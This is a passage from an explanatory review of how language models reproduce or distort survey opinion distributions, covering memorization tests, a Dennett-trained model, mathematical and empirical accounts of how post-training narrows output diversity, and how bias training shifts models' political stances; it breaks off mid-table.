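In September, Doudkin (2026) tested whether models had memorized survey answers, in *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels*. He used six multiple-answer questions from American, British and German surveys. When he named the survey and asked three models for the published percentages, with the option to say they did not know, they declined all 180 requests.

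Doudkin then pressed for a best recollection, and two of the models complied. Their average errors were 7.1 and 7.3 percentage points, compared with 7.7 and 8.8 when he asked for an estimate. The models had clearly not copied the published tables, or their errors would have been close to zero. For the share of Americans who had been victims of a crime, the answer got worse when Doudkin named the survey. The true figure was 3.9%, the ordinary estimate was 8.4% and the supposed recollection was 10.1%. But since the errors fell slightly on average, the models may have had a rough memory of the results and adjusted it.

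A model's refusal to quote a figure is weak evidence that the figure doesn't influence its estimates, because developers train chat models to admit uncertainty.

For a stricter test, Doudkin calculated results that nobody had published. He used individual records from the 2024 Cooperative Election Study, a large American survey, to find the percentage of people in three narrow groups who had experienced each of several life events. One group was men aged 18 to 29 in the South with no education beyond high school. Using the national percentages for every group gave an average error of 7.0 points. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini had an average error of 7.7 points when they answered as members of the groups, even after Doudkin chose the better of two answer formats for each comparison, and 7.5 points when he asked them for the percentages directly.

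The models therefore did no better than the national figures alone, although Doudkin had deliberately chosen groups that differed from the country as a whole. The models may have relied on remembered national figures, or their training data may have contained more information about the country than about small groups within it. Both models are weak by current standards, and the strongest model tested by Bang and colleagues did predict group results better than the national figures do. Doudkin has a commercial interest in synthetic survey panels, but his results count against the usual way of validating them.

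Neither study can show that a model has no memory of a survey. It is safer to use answers the model could not have seen, such as the unpublished noodle data or polls taken after its training ended.

### A population of one

Training on a single author is a harder test of whether a model avoids memorising its training text, because the fine-tuning data are small and the author's phrases recur throughout them. In *Creating a large language model of a philosopher*, Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on 15 books and 269 articles by the philosopher Daniel Dennett. The training data came to about three million tokens, and the model went through them four times.

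The researchers asked Dennett ten new questions and collected four answers to each from the model, without picking the best ones. They asked 25 experts on Dennett's work to find his answer among the five. The experts were right 51% of the time. Guessing would have given 20%, and the researchers had expected at least 80%. An expert who recognised Dennett's answer 39% of the time and guessed the rest of the time would score 51%.

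Two of the questions were too easy because Dennett called the philosophers David Chalmers and Jerry Fodor "Dave" and "Jerry", while the model almost always used their surnames or a pronoun. On the other eight questions, the experts averaged 44%. But nine of the model's 40 answers fooled none of the experts, and some contradicted Dennett's known views.

A model could pass this test by reciting Dennett's books, so the researchers checked for copying. They added the training texts to the database of Turnitin, a plagiarism checker, which flagged none of the model's passages as similar. They also searched 3,240 words of model text for exact matches and found 21 of six or more words, mostly stock phrases such as "there is no such thing as".

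The model used Dennett's habitual phrases more often than he did. Its answers contained 124 different five-word strings from the training texts, or 38 per 1,000 words, compared with 24 per 1,000 in Dennett's own answers. The temperature of 0.7, which favours common wording, may have contributed.

Checks for matching words can miss other forms of recall. In one answer, the model wrote that *Freedom Evolves*, which Dennett published in 2003, would come out the following year. The model may have been drawing on a single text from about 2002, or combining the title with a general tendency to announce new books.

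The researchers asked Dennett and the model whether we could build a robot with beliefs, and the model's answer was closer to most of Dennett's writing than his own was. The model answered yes, and 11 of the 25 experts mistook this for Dennett's answer. Only five chose his actual answer, in which he denied that today's smart machines have beliefs. Eric Schwitzgebel (2025), in *DigiDan's "Mistake"*, explains that Dennett had attributed beliefs even to chess computers for most of his career and became more sceptical about AI towards its end. The later view took up a much smaller part of his work, so a model that had learned the overall pattern gave the earlier one.

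Dennett told the researchers that he wished he had added a sentence to his answer, because he still regarded chess computers as very limited agents with beliefs about the game. The two answers were therefore closer than they seemed. Schwitzgebel thinks a replica could better reflect an author's current views if its developers gave recent writing more weight, but he warns that relying too heavily on a few texts could make its answers strange or unstable.

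## Why does post-training narrow the range of answers?

Post-training affects nearly everything chat models write, whereas they copy long passages in only a few of their replies. In *Predicting vs. Acting*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) collected 100 replies to each of 80 short prompts from models trained with RLHF. On average, the most common ten-word phrase appeared in 60 of the 100 replies to a prompt. As they wrote, these models gave the most likely next token an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with less than 0.7 for base models.

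Lowering the temperature would also make a model more confident, but it would do so on every text. The RLHF models were unusually confident only on text they had generated. On text written by people, they were about as uncertain as base models, or slightly more uncertain.

Some of this narrowing follows from the objective of preference training, and some comes from the example answers that developers use for supervised fine-tuning.

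### What preference training aims for

In RLHF, the reward model gives each answer a reward, r(a). Training then looks for the probabilities π(a) that maximise the average reward, minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model, π_ref. The reference is usually the model as it stood before this stage. The quantity to maximise is:

Σ π(a) r(a) − β KL(π‖π_ref)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible model gives each answer the probability

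π*(a) = π_ref(a) exp(r(a)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check this, we can use the formula for π* to rewrite the objective as β ln Z − β KL(π‖π*). Training can't change the first term, and the divergence in the second is smallest when π equals π*. DPO has the same optimum.

Z cancels in the ratio of two answers' probabilities, so training multiplies the odds of one answer against another by exp(gap/β), where the gap is the first answer's reward minus the second's. Suppose the reference model, like its population, answers yes 60% of the time and no 40%. The table shows how often the trained model answers yes.

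| β | Equal rewards | Yes ahead by 0.1 | Yes ahead by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 62% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 65% | 92% |
| 0.1 | 60% | 80% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01 | 60% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

If the rewards are equal, the split survives at any β. Otherwise, a weak penalty turns a small difference in reward into near-unanimity.

Hiring representative raters would not prevent this narrowing. Suppose that 60% of raters choose yes over no, as the population would. A standard reward model turns those choices into a reward gap of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. A model that already says yes 60% of the time will then say yes 69% of the time at β = 1 and 99% of the time at β = 0.1, because training applies a preference that the model had already learned a second time. DPO on survey answers has the same problem.

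### Why the penalty does not preserve variety

The penalty keeps a model close to its reference, but it often doesn't preserve the variety of the model's answers. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) uses the formula above to show why. At β = 0.001, which the paper describes as a common value, a reward gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds by e¹⁰⁰, which is more than 10⁴³. Better training or more data would not help, because this narrow distribution is the one that maximizes the objective.

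*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same formula to argue the opposite, that the penalty prevents collapse, because any answer with some probability in the reference model keeps some probability after training. The premise is correct, but the remaining probability can be tiny. In the example with a gap of 1 and β = 0.1, the model answers no about once in 33,000 times, although 40% of the population would.

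*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains more accurately that the pressure to collapse comes from maximising the average reward, which is highest when the model always gives the best-rewarded answer. The penalty only counteracts this pressure, so the result depends on how carefully developers set β.

Some developers reverse the penalty and use KL(π_ref‖π), hoping that the model will have to cover everything the reference model covered. This changes the optimum and leads to a smaller increase in the share of yes. With a reward gap of 1, the share would still rise to 85% at β = 0.5 and 96% at β = 0.1. GX-Chen and colleagues find that the direction of the penalty matters less than its strength and the size of the reward gaps.

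The penalty also can't correct a model that was already too narrow before preference training. If a model answers yes 95% of the time after supervised fine-tuning, and preference training rewards both answers equally, it will still answer yes 95% of the time at every value of β.

GX-Chen and colleagues propose a remedy that raises the rewards of good but rare answers until all good answers are equally likely. This suits tasks such as designing molecules, where researchers want many different solutions. It would not make a model representative, because it would turn a population's 60–40 split into 50–50.

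### Why equally good answers earn different rewards

On a matter of opinion or taste, raters might give equally good answers the same reward, which would leave their proportions unchanged. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters instead favour typical text. Psychologists have long found that people like what is familiar and tend to believe what is easy to read. The paper models an answer's reward as its true quality plus a bonus for typicality:

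r(a) = quality(a) + α ln π_ref(a)

It measures how typical an answer is by the probability a base model assigns to it. If α is above zero, raters prefer the more typical of two equally good answers.

To estimate α, the researchers used HelpSteer, a collection of chat replies that people had rated separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They found 6,874 pairs of replies that shared a prompt and a correctness rating. Within these pairs, the reply to which a base model assigned a higher probability tended to be rated more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 ± 0.07 with one base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with another.

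Putting this reward into the formula for π* raises the reference probabilities to the power 1 + α/β. For equally good answers, this has the same effect as lowering the temperature. With α = 0.57 and β = 0.1, the power is 6.7, and a 60–40 split between two such answers becomes 94–6.

That figure is only an illustration, because the helpfulness ratings and a reward model's scores may use different scales. *Verbalized Sampling* also estimated α from the average log probability per token, while the formula uses the log probability of the whole answer. The two are the same for a one-token answer, but for a 200-token reply the power would be only about 1.03, so the bias may narrow long replies much less than the formula suggests.

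The evidence that raters are biased toward typical replies is also open to question. Two equally correct replies can differ in clarity or completeness, and the clearer one may be both more typical and more helpful. Some of the measured preference could therefore be for better writing, which would still narrow the model's answers but would be harder to call a bias.

### How pooling raters rewards compromise

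Raters also disagree, and a standard reward model is trained on their combined choices without information about who made each one. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that the resulting rewards rank answers by Borda count, a measure from voting theory that here means the average probability that a rater prefers an answer to another one. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs of answers, and a reward model flexible enough to give each answer any score.

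Suppose a question about taxes has three possible answers: raise them, keep them as they are, or lower them. Forty-five percent of the raters rank the answers in that order, 40% rank them in the reverse order, and 15% rank keeping first, raising second, and lowering last.

Keeping taxes the same beats raising them by 55% to 45% and beats lowering them by 60% to 40%, so its Borda count is 57.5%. The table compares this with the other answers. Its last column shows the result of preference training on these comparisons, with β = 0.1, for a model that starts with the population's first choices.

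| Answer | First choice | Borda count | Share after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise taxes | 45% | 52.5% | 43% |
| Keep taxes as they are | 15% | 57.5% | 56% |
| Lower taxes | 40% | 40% | 1% |

The model now usually gives the answer that the fewest people would have chosen first, because it is almost everyone's second choice. It hardly ever gives the answer that 40% of people would have given. This can happen even if the sample of raters is unbiased and they make no mistakes in their ratings.

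Comparisons also record only which answer a rater prefers, not how strongly. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company that trains a college-admissions chatbot on its customers' choices. Most customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. For the others, the information could determine whether they can afford college. After training, the chatbot mentions the grant less often, although mentioning it would do more good than harm overall.

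Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average strength of preference from comparisons alone. They also warn that giving more weight to strong preferences could let a few people with extreme views dominate.

### Which stage does the damage?

These arguments make preference training a plausible cause, but it is easy to settle on that explanation too soon. An early forum report from 2022 described an OpenAI model that answered the question "are bugs real?" in almost the same words every time, even at temperature 1, and strongly tended to pick 97 when asked for a random number up to 100. Its author attributed this behavior to RLHF, but later learned from several sources that OpenAI had not used RLHF on that model, and added a correction. OpenAI had used the same human feedback data with a different training method.

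Some developers now release a copy of their model after each training stage, so researchers can test the stages separately. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, tested the copies of OLMo-2. They described a distribution to the model, such as 70% A and 30% B, asked it to draw one answer, and repeated this 200 times. They used five distributions and measured the total variation distance between the distribution of the answers and the target.

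Ziaei used personas and questions from the World Values Survey to test the line of models from the Llama 3.1 70B base model to Tulu 3. The table gives the ratio of the models' standard deviation to people's. The last stage in both lines is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards answers that a program can check, such as the solution to a math problem.

| Stage | OLMo-2: distance from the target | Tulu 3: spread compared with people's |
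|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.236 | 1.22 |
| After SFT | 0.321 | 0.59 |
| After DPO | 0.411 | 0.64 |
| After RLVR | 0.442 | 0.60 |

OLMo-2 got worse at every stage, by about the same amount after SFT as after DPO. A completely collapsed model, which always gives the most likely answer, would score 0.54 on these five targets, and the final version was most of the way there. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) found the same pattern with a different test. The variety of OLMo-2's replies to open-ended requests fell after SFT, again after DPO and again after RLVR. The researchers had registered all three predictions in advance.

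In the Tulu line, SFT removed half the spread and the later stages made little difference. Ziaei's use of temperature 0 probably explains part of this contrast. If DPO raises the most likely answer's probability from 60% to 99%, the output stays the same, so the test can't detect this kind of narrowing. The halving at SFT is a different effect, in which the most likely answers for different personas became more alike.

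Some of the spread that Tulu lost in SFT was error. The base model's answers were too varied and missed the respondents' answers by 1.12 points on average, compared with 0.93 after SFT. But the share of exactly correct answers rose by only 0.9 percentage points, and the model represented the population less accurately overall, as the Wasserstein-1 distance between its answers and people's grew from 0.52 to 0.71.

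### Collapse without preference training

Jang and colleagues also compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of three other models on the same five targets.

| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.20 | 0.54 |

Mistral's developers describe its post-training as supervised fine-tuning without RLHF, yet its distance from the targets more than doubled, so preference training is not necessary for collapse. Llama had been through RLHF, but its distance increased less, and on one target, a 70–30 split, it fell from 0.15 to 0.02. Qwen's score of 0.54 is what a model would get by always giving the most likely answer. The models differ in too many other ways to rank the training methods from this table.

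The damage seems to come from training a model to follow instructions, not from further training in general. Jang and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Coder, which is the same base model trained further on trillions of tokens of text and code that are not instructions. Its distance was 0.168, slightly better than the base model's 0.203.

In another experiment, the researchers directly varied the amount of instruction tuning. They subtracted a base model's parameters from those of its tuned version to find how much tuning had changed each one. They then added different fractions of these changes to the base model and kept the prompt the same.

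| Share of the change added | OLMo-2 (base to SFT) | Qwen2.5 (base to instruction-tuned) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.236 | 0.198 |
| 100% | 0.317 | 0.459 |
| 125% | 0.410 | 0.519 |

Increasing the change beyond what the developers had made moved both models further from the targets. For Qwen, the probability of the most likely answer also rose, from 0.59 in the base model to 0.95 at the largest setting. These results show that the problem is in the model's parameters, not in the wording of the prompt, but they don't show which instruction examples cause it.

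A model could fail at the artificial task of drawing from a stated distribution and still reflect the variety of people's opinions. But Jang and colleagues saw similar behaviour in GPT-4o with personas and survey questions from the Pew Research Center. They asked five personas the same 20 questions, 50 times each. For 57% of the combinations of persona and question, all 50 answers were the same. One person might well give the same answer 50 times, but the people who fit a persona disagree with one another.

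### Whose examples the model learns from

The damage from SFT is consistent with the cross-entropy argument that SFT should bring a model towards its training population, because instruction tuning has a different training population from pretraining. Skobelev and colleagues show that SFT has no built-in tendency to narrow a model's answers. But if the example answers are all alike, a model that learns them well will also give answers that are all alike.

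In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) traced this effect in Olmo 3, a later model in the OLMo series. Its developers trained the same 7-billion-parameter base model in three different ways and released all three versions.

- **Think** learned to reason before answering, from about 2.3 million examples written by just two other models. It then went through DPO and reinforcement learning.
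- **Instruct** began as a copy of Think after SFT. It then had its own SFT on about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, followed by DPO and reinforcement learning.
- **RL-Zero** went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

The researchers generated 16 answers to each prompt in 15 sets of tasks, then measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table gives the change in this variety at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's variety.

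| Version | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

SFT narrowed the answers when its examples came from two models, but Instruct's second round of SFT, which used examples from more sources, recovered about 40% of the lost variety. DPO then removed much more variety from Instruct than from Think, probably because Think had little left.

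Maximising reward did not cause the expected collapse in RL-Zero, partly because a program that checks mathematics gives every correct solution the same reward. Equal rewards leave the proportions among those solutions unchanged. Most of the tasks also had little to do with what RL-Zero was rewarded for. On creative writing, it kept all of the base model's variety, but its stories were no better than the base model's.

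Think and Instruct differ in several ways besides the number of sources, so this comparison can't show that the number of sources alone caused the difference. The researchers also sampled at a temperature of 0.6 rather than the 1 that the base model's developers recommend, so the percentages don't exactly match the models' own probabilities.

Think lost the most variety on tasks that call for a range of views. On PRISM, a set of prompts that includes contested topics, it lost 78% of the base model's variety. Counting different words would have missed such losses. In creative writing, a measure of varied wording rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in the final version of Think, while a measure of varied meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

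### When less variety is an improvement

Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes. If a base model gives 16 different answers to an arithmetic problem, at least 15 are wrong, and losing those is an improvement. Karouzos and colleagues separated this loss from the loss of variety among correct answers by measuring how much the correct answers differed from one another. Narrowing among correct answers accounted for only 38% of the lost variety on a set of short programming problems, but 83% on a test of following precise instructions.

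Narrower models can be more useful even on tasks without right answers. Another language model, acting as judge, preferred the stories by Think and Instruct to the base model's more than 97% of the time. Li and colleagues hypothesize that good long answers may need some predictability, because a writer who begins an explanation has to know roughly where it is going. The phrases that recur across an RLHF model's replies may serve as a fixed outline. This hypothesis applies more to essays than to one-word answers.

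On a question of opinion there are no wrong answers to remove, apart from incoherent ones. Losing variety there means losing people's views.

### Differences between simulated people

A model can produce varied answers without representing a varied population. If every simulated person picks a colour at random each time they are asked, the answers will vary widely, but the people will all be alike. Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2025), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, therefore compared how much one person's answers vary with how much people differ from one another. They use the term "conceptual diversity" for differences in how people understand a concept.

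In one task, 150 simulated people each chose a colour for words such as "chalk" and "obligation", and then chose again. Real people's two choices for a word tend to be closer to each other than to other people's choices. The difference between the variation across people and the variation within one person was 15.82 for real people, and lower for every model.

In another task, the models judged which of two animals or politicians was more like a third. Murthy and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate the probability that a group contained more than one concept of each animal or politician. Among real people, this probability averaged 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for politicians. Most of the models scored far lower, and they generally showed no more disagreement about politicians than about animals. The researchers speculate that developers may pay special attention to political topics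 in preference training, but the study did not test this.

To isolate the effect of preference training, the researchers compared five pairs of models. In most pairs, both models had been through SFT or similar training, but only one had then gone through preference training. Preference training reduced conceptual diversity in both tasks, although one pair, based on Google's Gemma, did not follow this pattern consistently. The average drop in the colour task was about 0.5, which is small compared with the human score of 15.82. All the models had 7 billion parameters, and most of the preference training used feedback from other models instead of people, so larger models trained on human ratings may behave differently.

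Giving the models personas did not make up the difference. Putting unrelated or scrambled text before the question increased diversity more than personas did, which suggests much of the added variety was noise. Murthy and colleagues also raised the temperature, which had a smaller effect in the colour task and often produced incoherent answers.

### Can further training undo the narrowing?

Fine-tuning on survey data can restore variety in one-letter answers to familiar questions, but variety in open-ended writing may be harder to restore. Li and colleagues gave base and RLHF models the same extra training on ordinary text, including web pages and encyclopedia articles, and then tested how well they predicted more of it. The RLHF models still did worse than the base models. The same was true for chat conversations, the kind of text RLHF is meant to prepare a model for.

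## How does training against bias and offence shift the answers?

Post-training also changes which views a model expresses. Some people hold prejudiced, rude or unpopular opinions, and developers don't want a chat assistant to repeat them. If training removes those opinions, the model's answers will differ from those of its training population in a predictable direction.

### Four ways to remove an opinion

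Suppose that 20% of the posts about some minority are hostile, and developers filter the training text in a way that removes half of the hostile posts and 5% of the others. Out of every 100 posts, 10 hostile ones and 76 others remain. If a model matches the filtered text perfectly, about 12% of the posts it writes about that minority will be hostile.

Guidelines for raters take effect later, during preference training. A rater who shares a hostile view may still mark down a reply that expresses it, because the instructions say to. If polite replies earn 1 more point of reward than hostile ones, the hostile share of replies falls from 20% to 3% at β = 0.5, according to the formula for the best possible model. Companies differ in how much they instruct raters. In 2022, according to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Anthropic left its raters largely free to interpret what they were rating,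 while DeepMind gave its raters written rules.

Developers can also write down principles and have a model choose which of two replies fits them better. The preferences then come from the developers and the judging model instead of human raters.

Finally, developers can train a model to refuse some requests. Suppose the original model gives 20 hostile answers and 80 others, and training makes it refuse to give 80% of the hostile answers and 10% of the others. That leaves 4 hostile answers and 72 others, so a researcher who discards the refusals will conclude that about 5% of the population is hostile.

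D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026), in *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, describe RLHF as a mixture of survey research and content moderation. Like a survey, it collects and combines people's judgements, but it falls short of survey standards. Developers do not properly define the population their raters represent, they tell raters in advance what good behaviour means, and they filter out or merge disagreements. Like moderation, RLHF determines what a model may write, but the rules end up inside the model, where outsiders can't easily examine them. The paper relies on OpenAI's public documents, so it may miss internal checks. Still, the comparison explains why nobody should expect RLHF to produce a representative model, since moderation is meant to suppress some of the opinions that a survey would record.

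### Whose views OpenAI's early models matched

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) made the first large comparison of language models with public opinion in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*. They put 1,498 Pew survey questions to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, all now long out of date. For each question, they compared the model's probabilities for the options with the answers of the American public and of 60 demographic groups. Their score is 1 minus the Wasserstein distance, scaled so that 1 is a perfect match and 0 is the worst possible.

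The base models' answers came closest to those of people with low incomes, political moderates, Protestants and Catholics. The answers of OpenAI's feedback-trained models came closest to those of people who were liberal, well educated and well paid. The table compares a base model, davinci, with text-davinci-003, the most recent feedback-trained model in the study.

| Group | davinci | text-davinci-003 | Change |
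|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 | −0.111 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 | −0.087 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 | −0.053 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 | −0.057 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 | −0.109 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 | −0.069 |

Text-davinci-003 matched liberals less well than davinci did, although people often cite this study as showing that human feedback moved models towards liberals. It ended up closer to liberals than to conservatives only because its match with conservatives fell further. Much of the general decline probably comes from its answers varying less, since it typically put more than 99% of its probability on one option. For example, its answers expressed approval of President Biden more than 99% of the time, a higher rate than among Democrats. When the researchers instead compared it with each group's most common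 answers, it came close to liberals and moderates, except on religion, where it was closer to conservatives.

AI21's feedback-trained model still matched moderates best. Its score for very conservative people fell from 0.805 to 0.778, while its score for very liberal people hardly changed. OpenAI's model shifted in the same direction, but much more. The effects of human feedback can evidently differ a lot between companies.

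The raters are an obvious possible cause of the shift. The groups that OpenAI's models matched best resemble the young, educated contractors who worked on InstructGPT. Almost none of those contractors were over 65, and the models matched people over 65 badly. But the base models, which were trained without raters, also matched older people badly, and OpenAI's commercial models may have had different raters from InstructGPT.

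The base models' results in the comparison are also in some doubt. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues showed that a model that chooses almost at random will seem to resemble whichever group is most evenly divided. Santurkar and colleagues got similar results when they changed the order of the options, but this doesn't rule out the problem, because a model choosing at random would also give similar results in any order.

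### Has the lean lasted?

Most newer models still lean left on political tests. *PoliticsBench* (2026) put eight models through role-play conversations and scored them from −100 (most conservative) to +100 (most liberal). Seven scored between 19 and 39. The eighth, Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, averaged slightly right of centre, but not significantly so. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (Chen and Elderson Nosti, 2026) compared models' votes on real motions with those of political parties. The models were left-leaning or centrist, and clearly negative towards right-wing conservative parties.

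The size of the lean depends heavily on the test. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) gave models 300 versions of the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire that places people on an economic and a social scale. Most models were on average left-wing and libertarian, but the language, instructions and answer format all shifted their positions considerably.

In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) compared models' answers to questions of general principle with their votes on real Swiss referendums. On Smartvote, a Swiss questionnaire that matches voters with parties, the models agreed most with the left and progressively less with parties further right. On the referendums, they agreed most with two centre parties, Die Mitte and the FDP. Two models voted no on 83% to 94% of the referendums, whether the proposal was progressive or conservative. This may be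 because a general question about helping the poor has an answer that sounds kinder, while a bill also has costs and details to object to.

Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, argues that the questionnaires may create the political lean. She gave 84 unfinished sentences to Llama 3.1 8B before and after post-training. The base model continued "The Heritage Foundation promotes..." in the voice of that conservative think tank, praising free enterprise and traditional values. The post-trained version explained what the think tank is and listed its positions. It wrote balanced text on every political prompt, which a questionnaire that accepts only "agree" or "disagree" doesn't allow.

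Other models also become more neutral. When *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) tested political stances using politicians' social media posts, instruction tuning raised the share of neutral answers from 3.1% to 22.1% for a Gemma model, from 0% to 11.4% for a Llama model and from 5.1% to 16.2% for a Qwen model.

Tam's argument is a good reason not to assume that a chat assistant will preach. It is less reassuring for anyone who uses synthetic respondents, because most survey questions do force a choice. Neutral answers can also be unrepresentative. If 45% of people support a policy, 45% oppose it and 10% are undecided, a model that always sets out both sides represents only the undecided 10%.

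### Bias in the text and correction of the text

A model may lean left because its training text does. In that case, it represents its training population accurately, even if it misrepresents the public. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, used language models to classify large samples of documents from six training datasets and found more left-leaning than right-leaning documents in all six.

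| Data | Political documents | Left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one |
|---|---|---|
| Four pretraining datasets | 4.5% to 6.2% | 1.7 to 2.6 |
| OLMo 3's SFT data | 2.6% | 6.3 |
| OLMo 3's DPO data | 2.3% | 4.5 |

OLMo 3's base model already took the same side as the finished model on the policy issues tested, although less consistently. This suggests that pretraining set the direction and post-training strengthened it. *Benchmarking Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise reports that earlier, mostly American studies found a stronger left lean in instruction-tuned models than in their base models.

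Across eight policy issues, the correlation between the stances in the data and those of the model was 0.91 or 0.92 for OLMo 3's base model and 0.96 after SFT. But the pretraining datasets agree with one another just as closely (0.96 on average), so a model's stances would correlate with almost any of them. Ceron and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown cause and effect. They also counted documents, which is a poor measure of how many people hold each view.

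Experiments give better evidence about causes. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, fine-tuned base models on two popular sets of example answers and tracked how the models' stances changed. One set, WildChat, contains people's conversations with GPT-3.5, which often gave neutral replies. Training a small Llama model on it raised the share of neutral answers about immigration by 38 percentage points, mostly within the first tenth of training. Training on the other set, Alpaca, which contains machine-written tasks, left the neutral share almost unchanged but raised the share of answers in favour of immigration by 15 points. A model trained on a cautious model's answers can therefore become cautious too, even if its developer never chose that.

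Preference training on a standard dataset changed the models' stances less, because the preferred and rejected replies usually expressed similar views. Bhatia and colleagues call the changes minimal. That is fair for DPO, at least in its effect on support, as it raised the share of answers supporting action on climate change by 1 point. But PPO, the reinforcement learning method behind early RLHF, raised that share by 20 points, and SimPO, a variant of DPO, raised it by 27.

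Some kinds of training remove a model's lean more easily than others. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) chose survey questions whose majority answer differs between Democrats and Republicans, or between pairs of educational or religious groups. They trained three base models on mixtures of the two groups' answers, with one group's share ranging from 0% to 100%. On the subjects covered in training, the models leaned further towards the group with the larger share than the mixture did.

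This happened after SFT too, which is surprising, since cross-entropy is lowest when a model reproduces the mixture of answers in its training data. Scoring only the top answer would exaggerate any majority, but the researchers found the same pattern in the full probabilities. Their training sets were small, with at most 200 questions, each reworded 25 times, so the models may not have learned the proportions well.

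The researchers then tried to remove the lean from Llama models. A second round of SFT on a roughly even mixture brought them back to equal agreement with Democrats and Republicans, however strong the original lean. DPO on an even mixture barely changed the lean. A developer who discovers a lean after SFT therefore can't count on balanced preference data to correct it.

Training on one subject can also shift a model's views on others. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 200 factually defensible answers about economics. Right-leaning answers moved the model to the right on criminal justice and the environment, and left-leaning answers moved it to the left. Training on workplace advice written in the style of a human resources consultant also affected its answers on other subjects. Training a model to avoid prejudice could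 therefore plausibly change its opinions about taxes too. Measuring how much of the lean comes from such training would require training the same model with and without it, which none of these studies did.

### Answers that make the speaker look good

People tend to give survey answers that make them look good, which researchers call social desirability bias. Chapala, Mironov and Deng (2025), in *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling*, tested whether synthetic respondents do this more than people. They gave three models 5,441 personas and ten questions from the 2020 American National Election Studies. Nine of the questions had an answer that the researchers judged more socially desirable, such as more government spending to help people pay for health insurance.

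For most questions without an ordered scale, the desirability gap is the share of synthetic respondents who give the desirable answer minus the share of people who do. For questions with a scale, it is the difference between the two groups' average answers, divided by the length of the scale. The average gap was positive for all three models: 0.22 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.12 for Llama-3.1-70B and 0.19 for GPT-4.1-mini. Since real respondents also bias their answers towards the desirable ones, the models exaggerated a bias already in the survey data.

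The desirable answer was also the more left-wing one on all nine questions, so politics could explain part of the gap. But left and right differed little on two of the questions, about drug addiction and gender roles. All three models still had a positive gap on drug addiction, and two of the three had one on gender roles. Politics is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap, though this evidence comes from only two questions.

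The researchers tried four changes to the prompts. The table shows how each changed the average size of the gap, ignoring its direction. Negative numbers are improvements.

| Prompt | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (size of the gap) | 0.314 | 0.178 | 0.198 |
| Neutral wording in the third person | −0.065 | +0.043 | −0.050 |
| Question reversed (six questions only) | +0.012 | +0.157 | +0.114 |
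| Instruction to be logical and objective | −0.051 | −0.018 | +0.042 |
| Request for honesty, with a promise not to judge | −0.043 | +0.020 | +0.065 |

Asking what "this respondent" would think worked best, but it helped only two of the models. Most of the changes in the table are too uncertain to generalise beyond these questions. Promising not to judge, as survey researchers do with people, made GPT-4.1-mini worse. Asking for honest personal feelings may draw out the assistant's usual answer instead of the persona's.

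A model can also give the same opinion regardless of whom it is simulating. Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys*, had three models write claims from the viewpoint of people with different traits, then answer 16 questions from the World Values Survey. On half of the questions, the claims took the same side whatever the traits. In one case, a man born in the 1970s with a mid-level education had agreed that university matters more for a boy than for a girl, but the model simulating him strongly disagreed.

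Yu and colleagues attribute the fixed opinions to RLHF, but they did not test any base models. The fixed opinion was not always progressive, since the models also favoured video surveillance in public places for every type of person. Training against prejudice would explain the answer about university much better than the answer about surveillance.

### Too many minorities in an imaginary America

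A model trained to include minorities may overrepresent them. In *ChatGPT vs Social Surveys*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 draw random samples of 200 Americans. The table gives the range across samples from three differently worded prompts.

| Group | GPT-3.5's samples | 2020 census |
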